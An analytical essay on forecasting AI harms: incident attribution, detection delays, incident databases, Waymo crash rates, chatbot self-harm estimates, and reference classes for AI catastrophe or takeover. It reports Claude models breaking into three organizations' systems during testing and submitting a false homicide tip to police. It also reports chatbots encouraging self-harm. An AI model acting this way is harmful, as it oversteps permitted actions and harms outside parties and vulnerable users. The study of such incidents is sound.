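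Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during the company's own testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models were able to break in only because of this human mistake, so a rule that excludes negligence could remove AI from the list of causes.

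When a criminal uses an AI agent for part of an attack, it is clear that a human intended harm but unclear how much the AI contributed. The criteria in *probability of ai caused disaster* exclude cases where an AI helps a human but takes no part in the decisions. The case is borderline if a human picks the target and the agent chooses how to break into the network. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked about attacks before 2025 that use large language models "in some important way". It resolved as no, so the vague wording mattered little, but if a chatbot had given some help in a serious attack, people would have disagreed about whether that help was "important".

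The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects crowd forecasts, reduced this problem in a question about AI-enabled cyberattacks by setting thresholds for disruption. The question excludes data breaches that don't disrupt operations and most disruptions of less than two hours. The crowd's final forecast was a 4% chance of a qualifying attack, and none occurred. The thresholds define how severe an attack must be, but someone still has to establish that AI enabled it.

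With the Boeing 737 MAX, the dispute is over whether the system was AI. Faulty sensor data caused the plane's automated control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly, and two crashes killed 346 people. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 3* covers the crashes but includes a note that it is unclear whether the software used machine learning or only sophisticated rules. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a separate incident monitor that labels events automatically. Its *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) classifies MCAS as AI because it makes automated decisions from sensor data, a criterion broad enough to include a thermostat.

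The base rate depends heavily on what counts as AI. The crash in October 2018 killed 189 people and the one in March 2019 killed 157, so each far exceeded the 50 deaths in the Forecasting Research Institute's question about 2050. A forecaster who counts MCAS as AI starts with two such events in less than five months, while one who doesn't may start with none. The number of entries also depends on how a database records the crashes. The AI Incident Database treats the second crash as a variant of the first, while the OECD monitor has at least one more entry for the same two crashes, OECD's *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020).

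Disagreement about attribution also affects forecasts of the largest harms. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about global catastrophes of any kind and about those caused by AI. The median expert attributes about 67% of the total risk to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and roughly 30% if progress is slow. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and considered the non-AI dangers substantial in their own right. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same wars and pandemics but give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

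Disease statistics also require judgement, since a patient who dies with influenza may have died of something else. A resolution rule doesn't have to find the true cause, as long as different people applying it reach the same answer, so it is reasonable to forecast "incidents added to this database next year". Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* describes another remedy, which is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. This takes more work, and some concepts, such as "disempowering humanity", remain ambiguous however many questions one asks.

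### Waiting, detecting and agreeing

A forecaster may have to wait for the event to happen, then for someone to detect it, and then for people to agree on its cause. In a single case, one of these delays can be much longer than another.

Claude submitted the Philadelphia tip on July 18, 2026. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The company published its report two days after that. The tip had been in the police website's records, marked as spam, but the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. Once Anthropic had found the tip, there was little dispute about the cause, because the company knew what instructions it had given the model. It had told Claude to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It had forbidden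 Claude to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

Some harms are known immediately, but establishing their causes can take years. People knew about the second 737 MAX crash almost at once, but the Ethiopian investigators did not publish their final report until December 2022, three years and nine months later. The US and French authorities issued separate comments on it the following month. A suicide is also known immediately, but a chatbot's role in it may emerge only when relatives read the conversations, and a court may then take years to rule on that role.

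Forecasts of a catastrophe take a long time to check mostly because people have to wait for the event. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave the AI-driven event in the 2050 question a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all. Together, these estimates imply about a 16% chance by 2031, so even forecasters who think the event more likely than not expect that the question will probably still be open in five years. In the meantime, forecasters who underestimate the risk may look more accurate. Sempere gives the example of a pandemic with a 2% chance of starting each year, which would take 50 years on average to arrive. Until it does, people who said roughly 0% will have the better record.

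Detection delay makes the latest figures too low, because they omit harms that nobody has discovered yet. If a harm becomes twice as frequent every six months and each case takes 12 weeks to surface, the cases discovered this week date from when the rate was about 27% lower than it is now. Epidemiologists also face late reports, but they can often correct for them because they know how much the counts for earlier weeks rose after they were first published. Known cases of AI harm are a poor basis for estimating the usual delay, because the cases that take longest to find are still missing.

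Diseases can stay hidden longer than any AI harm on record. HIV had been spreading for decades before doctors described AIDS in 1981. AI companies also have an advantage over doctors because they often keep logs, which they can search later for harm they missed. Anthropic found the three break-ins by going back through transcripts of its security tests.

But outsiders can't search those logs, so how long an incident goes undetected depends partly on when a company decides to look. Anthropic has encouraged other AI developers to do similar reviews. If they do, the number of known incidents may jump even if AI systems behave no worse than before.

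### When a warning changes the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AI-assisted fraud can affect what it predicts, because banks, developers and fraudsters may see it. Banks can add checks, and fraudsters can then look for a way around them. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected attackers to end up with the advantage, because defenders have to protect old computer systems and people who are easy to deceive.

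Developers also respond to incidents. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic told the police that it had ended the automated test behind the false tip and added another check for future tests. Any earlier estimate of how often that test produced false tips would therefore describe a process no longer in use.

A successful response makes the warning look like a false alarm. Suppose a forecaster correctly estimates a 40% chance that criminals will exploit a flaw in a widely used AI agent if nobody fixes it. The developer repairs the flaw in response to the warning, which lowers the chance to 5%. If no attack happens, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), while a colleague who dismissed the danger and said 5% gets 0.0025. The repair therefore gives the colleague a 95% chance of scoring better than the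 forecaster, even though the colleague underestimated the original risk.

Forecasters can be asked for the probability of harm from AI if nobody takes measures to prevent it, but as Sempere points out, that question can't be resolved once somebody does.

Incident records make prevented harm even harder to see. Atherton and McGregor would count a voice-cloning scam as a near harm if a bank employee stopped the victim from transferring the money. They would usually not count a robot that detected its own abnormal movement and shut down, because a built-in safeguard had worked as designed. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question likewise excludes attacks that defenders blocked before they caused disruption. These rules are reasonable for a record of harm, but under them the most effective safeguards appear least often in the records.

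A bad forecaster who warns of an imaginary danger can always claim that the warning prevented it. To distinguish an imaginary danger from a real one that was prevented, we need evidence from places where nobody acted on the warning. Suppose half of all companies repaired a flaw in their systems. If criminals broke into many of the others, the danger was real, but if nobody attacked them either, it was probably exaggerated. For a catastrophe that would affect the whole world, there may be no such comparison group.

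Forecasts can also help to bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry felt it had to meet. They argue that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent in the same way and may speed up development. Warnings can have this effect too. Sempere quotes a 2023 post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning about the dangers of AI, with doing more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject and helped the AI company DeepMind get funding. This is one person's opinion, and Altman may have meant it as a jab, but warnings could plausibly speed up development in this way.

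Forecasts can also change the course of an epidemic, since alarmed people may change their habits and so lower the peak. But the epidemic usually continues at a reduced rate, so epidemiologists can watch the reproduction number (R) fall and compare regions that responded early with regions that responded late. When the expected number of harmful events from AI is close to zero even without a response, forecasters who see none can't tell whether a response worked or the danger never existed.

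Forecasters can include the response to a harm in their predictions, but this is easier for fraud than for a catastrophe. The past growth of fraud losses already reflects the efforts of banks and the countermoves of criminals, so a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that both will continue much as before. That is a fair assumption for fraud. The response to a potential catastrophe has no precedent, and the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents disagreed about it. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so their probabilities are partly forecasts of what governments will do.

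### Five harms compared

Of the three AI harms in the table below, self-driving car crashes are the most like influenza because they are frequent enough to count, people usually notice them at once, and the vehicle's data can show whether the software was driving.

| Harm | Change in the system | Attribution | Delay | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal influenza | New strains, but the same way of spreading and the same hospital counts | Laboratory tests for admissions, a model for total deaths | Days to weeks | Lowers a peak that remains visible |
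| New pandemic | New pathogen, but a familiar process | Laboratory tests once scientists identify the pathogen, then excess deaths | Years to centuries of waiting, then usually weeks or months to detect it | Early containment can look like a false alarm |
| Self-driving car crashes | Frequent software updates on roads that change slowly | Usually clear whether software was driving, less clear who was at fault | Quick detection, with months or years to agree on the cause | Repairs should show up in later crash rates |
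| AI-assisted fraud | New tools and tactics within months | AI's part often unknown | Victims may notice late or never, and totals are annual | Banks and criminals keep adapting to each other |
| AI catastrophe | The system responsible may not exist yet | Disputed wherever AI is one cause among several | Possibly decades of waiting, or no event at all | Successful prevention and a nonexistent danger both give a count of zero |

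## What base rates can be taken from records of AI incidents?

A base rate for AI harm requires a count of past cases and a measure of exposure. Several organizations now publish counts, which are rising fast. These counts are a poor guide to how often AI harms people, because they also rise when more people use AI and when journalists and editors look harder for cases. Driverless cars are the main exception, because their operators have to report crashes and the distance the cars drive is public.

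### Who records what

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, which human editors then review. Several reports often describe the same incident. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) puts the total at 6,173 reports in May 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, counts 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The yearly count was below 100 until 2022.

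Counts of new incidents depend on what the database's editors were working on as well as on what happened. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026. At least 15 of them concern AI-generated or manipulated media in Kosovo. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed fake election videos there and searched the local press for earlier cases. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland that dates from June 2021. The roundup for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new incidents, so the Kosovo search alone accounts for about a third of the increase between the two batches. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur.

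The OECD's automated monitor covers far more news. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then classify the events that mention AI as incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated news. In September 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards.

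That total is far larger than the AI Incident Database's, but it includes entries that don't describe harms, such as a bank chief executive's warning about job losses and a US Air Force plan to buy combat drones, both from September 2026. Some events also appear more than once, because the software tends to treat articles published more than four days after an event as describing a new event. Stanford HAI leaves out the hazards and finds a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention.

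The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by type and severity, so it can't independently confirm that database's trends. The classification is also uncertain. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that two experts separately rated ten incidents for severity on each of ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The best language models matched the experts' agreed ratings at least as closely as the experts had matched each other, but anyone who wants a base rate for "severe" incidents still has to decide whose idea of severity to use.

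MIT also reports that the share of incidents involving fraud and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. The second share can fall even while the number of such incidents grows, if reports of fraud grow faster, so its decline doesn't show that AI became more reliable.

### What a count contains

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

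recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

Suppose a chatbot's users hold four times as many conversations as they did a year earlier, and each conversation is half as likely to cause harm. Suppose also that journalists have become more interested in these harms, so a larger share of them reaches the database.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
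| Harms per million conversations | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
| Actual harms | 200 | 400 | × 2 |
| Share of harms recorded | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

If exposure quadruples and the reporting rate rises by half, the number of recorded incidents can triple from 20 to 60 even though actual harm only doubles and the harm rate halves. If exposure had doubled and the reporting rate had stayed the same, the same 60 records would mean that the harm rate had risen by half. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the counts alone are not enough to distinguish such cases. To work out exposure, the harm rate or the reporting rate from the counts, a forecaster needs outside evidence on the other two.

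The formula also counts each record as one harm. But in the AI Incident Database, one entry may describe a single $13,000 extortion using a cloned voice, while another may describe how more than 8,000 people were wrongly banned from the chat service Discord.

### Extrapolating the count

In 2025 a team at a forecasting hackathon fitted a growth curve to the AI Incident Database and predicted that incidents would rise 6- to 11-fold within five years. The team used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, and gave recent years more weight. Its central forecast was 438 incidents in 2026 and 1,902 in 2030, with a 90% interval for 2030 of about 1,250 to 2,500.

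The headline multiples are too high even if the forecast for 2030 is right. The team divided that forecast by 215, which it labels as the figure for 2025 but is the same as its total for 2024. Dividing by 302, its own central forecast for 2025, would give about 4- to 8-fold growth. Dividing by the 362 incidents that Stanford HAI counts for 2025 would give 3.5- to 7-fold growth.

The team tested the method by forecasting 2022, 2023 and 2024, each from earlier data. The forecasts missed by 11% on average, compared with 14% for a simple rule that continued recent growth, and all three were too low. This is a fair result for one year ahead, but it is little evidence of accuracy five years ahead. The team also adjusted the width of its intervals until they covered those same three years, so that coverage isn't independent evidence that the intervals are reliable. It also built the model so that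 forecasts could not fall, which made a continued rise partly an assumption.

The prediction is easy to check as a forecast of database entries, and it may prove accurate. The editors added 466 incidents in the year to July 2026. To reach 1,902 in a year, they would have to work about four times as fast or hand much of the work to software, so whether the forecast comes true depends partly on the database's staff and funding. It doesn't predict a 6-fold rise in harm, let alone in danger per use. Records could rise 6-fold solely because use did, with the harm rate and the reporting rate unchanged.

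### Separating harm from use

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, sets out how to track harm and exposure separately. Its monitoring questions take the form "Among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?" The subjects can be people, conversations or machines, and the analyst has to choose which before counting.

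For each period, the framework ranks the evidence on harm and exposure in four tiers:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as crash filings.
- Tier 2 combines partial sources, such as a census and a survey, into an estimate.
- Tier 3 asks experts for a plausible range.
- Tier 4 is to give no estimate, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

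The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases mostly provide a minimum count of harms, since the true number can't be lower than the number recorded.

The change in the harm rate is the change in harm divided by the change in exposure. Each harm falls into one of four classes, depending on the two trends.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
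| Harm rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence can't establish either trend, the harm is unclassifiable. The method compares periods because a constant bias cancels out. A source that always misses 90% of cases still shows the right trend, even though its totals are far too low. Comparing periods helps less when media interest is growing, because the share of missed cases then changes.

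The class does not show how much harm was done. The chatbot in the example above would count as "mitigating", although it harmed twice as many people in the second year.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these conversations each year the AI encourages such thoughts or behavior, or fails to discourage them. They count such a response as harm whether or not anyone is injured afterwards.

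The researchers first looked at incident records. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found 2 matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 12 incidents involved between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two entries that summarize wider problems, such as OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The OECD monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories, the researchers were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

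No source counts the relevant conversations directly, so the researchers built a Tier 2 estimate in several steps.

The estimate of weekly US chatbot users starts from ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, who increased from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them are in the United States. ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main AI services fell from roughly 75% to 60% over the same period. Scaling up to include the other services gives 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

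OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Researchers applied this share to every service and every month, and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

Finally, they used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the AI responded badly. They assumed it did so 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September (after the release of GPT-5), and 8% from October (after an update).

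| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Exposure grew faster than harm, so the researchers classify the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. To allow for error, they assumed each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and drew random values from those ranges. The trend was mitigating in 58.6% of draws, unclassifiable in 31.6% and escalating in 9.8%. The factors of 2 and 1.5 are rough guesses.

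The conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's figures. Harm was calculated as exposure multiplied by the share of bad responses, so it could grow more slowly than exposure only if that share fell. The entire fall comes from OpenAI's own tests of its newer models. If those models improved but every rival stayed at 60%, the share would still have fallen, but only to a little over 40% in 2025 instead of 33%. OpenAI also tested its models on "challenging" conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones, which would make the harm totals too high as well.

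If the assumptions are right, the annual totals also hide a rise and fall in the number of bad responses. The same method gives about 31,000 a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 a week by July 2025 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025, despite seven times as many users as in January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two periods can't detect a rise and fall within one of them.

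These estimates can't be turned into a base rate for suicide, because nobody knows how many of the 4 million conversations contributed to an injury, and the few recorded deaths are a minimum. They do show how rarely private harms reach the news. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents in 2024, or about one for every 1.2 million bad responses.

Deliberate harm is even harder to estimate because criminals don't report how many attacks they attempt. The framework leaves cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassifiable for this reason. Abraham and colleagues estimated a trend for deepfakes, but they measured exposure by the number of users who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. That number may track interest in the tools, but it doesn't measure how many fakes people make or how many victims see them.

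### A test against mandatory records

Most AI harms have no other records to check an incident database against, but self-driving car collisions in California do. The state requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous miles every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database.

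Over the 85 months compared, the database had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. News reports of self-driving incidents reached the database 170 days late on average, but delay doesn't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction never produced a statistically significant correlation.

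The researchers then applied the same rules to both series to put each month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The two series received the same phase in 15.3% of months. Since 9.7% would match by chance, they calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

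A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Someone who knew only the database's phase for a given month could therefore have inferred almost nothing about the phase in the state's records. The database had no incidents in 54% of months, although Abraham and colleagues say at least one collision was reported in every month.

The test is somewhat unfair to the database. California's records include minor collisions that rarely make the news, and the database's series also included Tesla crashes and some cases from outside the state. A database of newsworthy failures might be a good guide to serious accidents even if it is a poor guide to minor collisions. But self-driving cars operate in public, a few well-known companies run them, and reporters follow them closely. News-based counts would probably do no better for harm in private conversations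 or for fraud that victims never notice.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can still learn from the database by reading the reports instead of running statistics on the counts. Using only the reports and their knowledge of the industry, they identified Waymo's first California incident in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Two of these events coincided with important changes in the state's data. The test was not blind, because they had already analyzed that data. It also showed changes in exposure, as companies expanded or withdrew, but did not produce a rate of harm.

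### Crashes per mile

Companies' crash reports and mileage allow a far better estimate. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
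| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human crash rates come from police reports on passenger vehicles, limited to the types of road where Waymo operates and excluding freeways. Waymo also adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others. The human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparing a company with the wrong city could make it look safer or more dangerous than it is.

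Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury, but human drivers fail to report about 32% of theirs to the police, so the company raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The correction is reasonable, but it uses a national average that may not fit these cities.

The figure for serious crashes is based on only about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, but even the top of that range is far below the human rate.

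The company calculated these figures itself, but other researchers can check them against the federal crash reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), although Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. The institute's figure is smaller than the company's 82% for injuries, but the two don't conflict, because the institute also counted minor crashes. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* summarizes a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles that found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

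Quartz (2026) mentions the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The rates therefore apply to those roads and may not hold on a snowy highway.

Death rates take much longer to measure. US traffic kills roughly 1.2 people per 100 million vehicle miles, so 271 million miles at that rate would produce only about 3 deaths. If driverless cars were exactly as deadly as average US traffic, the chance of no deaths in m miles would be e^(−λm), where λ is the death rate per mile. This chance falls to 5% after about 250 million miles, when λm is about 3. No deaths over that distance would be good evidence that a fleet is safer than average. If one death occurred, equally strong evidence would take about 395 million miles.

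Measuring the death rate is harder than showing that it is below average. An estimate accurate to within about 20% requires roughly 96 deaths, which would take 8 billion miles at the human rate and 40 billion at one-fifth of that rate. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, 8 billion miles would take 40 years, and the company would replace its software many times before then. A growing fleet would get there sooner. For now, the death rate is known only roughly, even though this is the best-measured AI harm and its injury rate is reliable.

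### Which companies have to report?

Better base rates for other harms would require similar reports from other companies. Mengesha and colleagues list the AI-specific reporting laws as of May 2026, and the rules on self-driving cars are older.

| Rule | Who reports, and what | Are the reports public? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers report serious incidents to national authorities | No duty to publish |
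| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers report serious incidents to the EU AI Office | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | A few leading AI developers report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | No duty to publish |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | No duty to publish |
| California's rules on testing self-driving cars | Companies report collisions and miles driven | Yes |
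| US federal order on automated driving | Operators report crashes, including minor ones | Yes |

Apart from the rules on cars, these laws will do little to help outside forecasters. Regulators may learn about incidents that never reach the news. But the EU's reports go to different authorities with no duty to combine them, and the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. The laws in California and New York cover events so severe that a year without any would be unsurprising. Even a published list of incidents would supply only the numerator of a harm rate. Abraham and colleagues point out that California's self-driving program is unusual because it also makes companies report their exposure.

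## Which past events can serve as a reference class for an AI catastrophe?

Incident records contain no AI catastrophe, so a forecaster who wants a base rate for one has to estimate it from other kinds of events. Researchers have tried wars, epidemics, earlier inventions, and the extinction of animal species after humans arrived. The resulting probabilities differ by a factor of more than a thousand because they depend on which events are chosen, an old difficulty in probability theory known as the reference class problem.

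### One event, many classes

Any event belongs to many classes, and an outcome may be common in one and rare in another. The reference class problem is deciding which class's frequency to use. The English logician John Venn illustrated it in the nineteenth century with the example of John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. In Venn's invented statistics, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis.

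More statistics of the same kind would not settle Smith's case. Suppose 1,000 English people and 1,000 people with tuberculosis have gone to Madeira, and 100 people belong to both groups. Venn's two figures would fit exactly if all 100 benefited and the other 900 English people were harmed, or if all 100 were harmed and the 900 foreigners with tuberculosis benefited. Smith's chance of harm could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%. Venn would use the figure for tuberculosis, because the state of a man's lungs probably matters more to his health than his place of birth. But he admitted that this was knowledge about causes from outside the statistics.

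The obvious remedy is to collect figures for English people with tuberculosis. A narrower class resembles the individual more closely but contains fewer cases, and Venn advised narrowing it only until the loss in numbers outweighs the gain in similarity. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For an AI catastrophe, the narrowest class is "catastrophes caused by advanced AI", which is empty, so the forecaster has to widen it and can do so in many ways.

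Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of the reference class problem, including the view that a probability is a degree of belief. Philosophers usually treat it as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also argues that calling a probability a degree of belief leaves open which facts should constrain the belief. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe as a personal judgement therefore still has to explain why it isn't 0.05%.

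The reference class problem matters less to someone who makes many predictions. Venn's insurer could set premiums from either table and be right on average, as long as customers didn't start choosing the cheaper one. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions, even though they can't solve it for an individual one. Someone forecasting an AI catastrophe can't rely on averages in this way, because whether AI causes a catastrophe is a single outcome.

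### Events that killed a large share of humanity

The most direct approach is to count past catastrophes of any kind. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. Under his strict definition, a catastrophe lasts less than a decade and kills at least 1% of humanity, which would now be more than 80 million people. He found 17 such events: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.1% to 3.8% a year, even assuming the true rate has been constant.

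For catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity, Steinhardt estimates a rate of 0.2% a year. This figure comes from a fitted curve and not from a count. Among events that killed at least 1%, he found that frequency was roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share of people killed. Events ten times as deadly should therefore be ten times as rare:

0.02 × (1% / 10%) = 0.002 per year

That is one such catastrophe every 500 years, or about a 5% chance in the next 25 years. The curve Marani and colleagues fitted to epidemics falls more slowly, with events ten times as intense only about five times as rare.

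The 1/r rule does not match the historical record for smaller events. It predicts that events killing at least 0.1% of humanity occur at a rate of 20% a year, but the observed rate is 8%. The rule could still be right if historians have missed many of the smaller disasters. Alternatively, the true curve may get steeper as death tolls rise, and the rule could then also overstate how often the largest catastrophes occur.

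The base rate also depends on the period chosen. Recorded catastrophes became more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. This was true even of famines, which better technology should have made rarer, so Steinhardt suspects that records improved. The last several decades have been unusually calm. In the first half of the twentieth century, nine famines and five major wars each killed at least 0.1% of humanity, compared with one famine and one major war in the second half.

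It is also unclear whether to count catastrophes per year. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous 1,900 years. If risk grows with economic activity rather than just with time, catastrophes should now be much more common per decade than in the past. Steinhardt sees no sign of this in his data, but he did not analyze it in detail.

The 0.2% rate covers catastrophes from all causes, and AI caused none of those in the record. Steinhardt concludes that being a new technology is not enough to make AI especially dangerous, because none of the many technologies invented over these centuries has directly caused a catastrophe on this scale. But he also sees a reason AI may be more dangerous than most inventions. Past catastrophes began either with natural events that were already large or with something able to spread, such as a pathogen that reproduces or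 an army that coordinates its members. AI systems can copy themselves, and developers could train them to coordinate in very large groups, a combination few other inventions have.

On this basis he expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. The 5% has a rough historical basis, but the extra 10 points are his own judgement about how much the similarities matter.

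### Extinctions and dominant species

Human extinction has no precedent, so forecasters have to draw on other kinds of events. Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause human extinction. The probabilities below cover the first 50 years after such an AI appears, and each is a weighted average of several estimates.

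| Reference class | Average | Reason to use it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0.005% | Whatever the cause, it has to kill almost everyone, which is difficult | An AI with goals could pursue survivors, but an asteroid cannot |
| Arrival of a newly dominant species | 6.7% | Most arguments about AI taking over are arguments about intelligence, so they should apply to clever animals too | Animals die out through hunting and disease, which may have no counterpart in AI, and humans get to design the AI |
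| Inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.9% | AI clearly is an invention | Someone has to judge which inventions would have seemed threatening |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | They are the closest relatives of future AI | There are too few deaths to extrapolate to 8 billion |
| Defective products | 2.3% | AI is a product, and there are good data on recalls | A product recall is very different from an extinction |

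The figure for other proposed causes is low partly because it includes many natural disasters. For example, an asteroid more than 10 kilometers wide has about a 0.003% chance of hitting Earth over 50 years in an average century. The highest estimate in the class is 0.056%, for a bioterrorist attack that kills 8 billion people, and it is extrapolated from much smaller attacks.

Estimates from this class may be too low or too high. People can only study a past in which no natural disaster killed everyone, so the record may make such disasters look rarer than they are. But Freitas-Groff included only threats with some empirical evidence behind them. If superhuman AI is a more speculative danger than those, even 0.005% could be too high.

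The estimate for dominant species begins with megafauna, the largest land animals. About half of these species died out after humans arrived. The result depends on which animals count as newly intelligent species. If only humans count, it is 50%. Humans are one of eight great ape species, and the other seven have caused no known extinctions, so the average for great apes is 6.25% per species. The average for all 450 primate species is 0.11%.

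Freitas-Groff averages all three with other estimates, such as one based on how introduced mammals affected island birds. He also gives some weight to the possibility that AI would change the world no faster than a new species does, which would mean almost no extinctions within 50 years. His result is somewhat uncertain because his summary gives the average as 6.7%, while his detailed analysis gives it as 8.2%.

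It is debatable whether the harmless apes should lower the estimate. They show that a fairly intelligent species can exist for a long time without wiping out others, but gorillas are not much like an AI that is more capable than humans. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that humans, the one species that caused mass extinctions, are probably also the most intelligent, so they could be the best comparison for such an AI.

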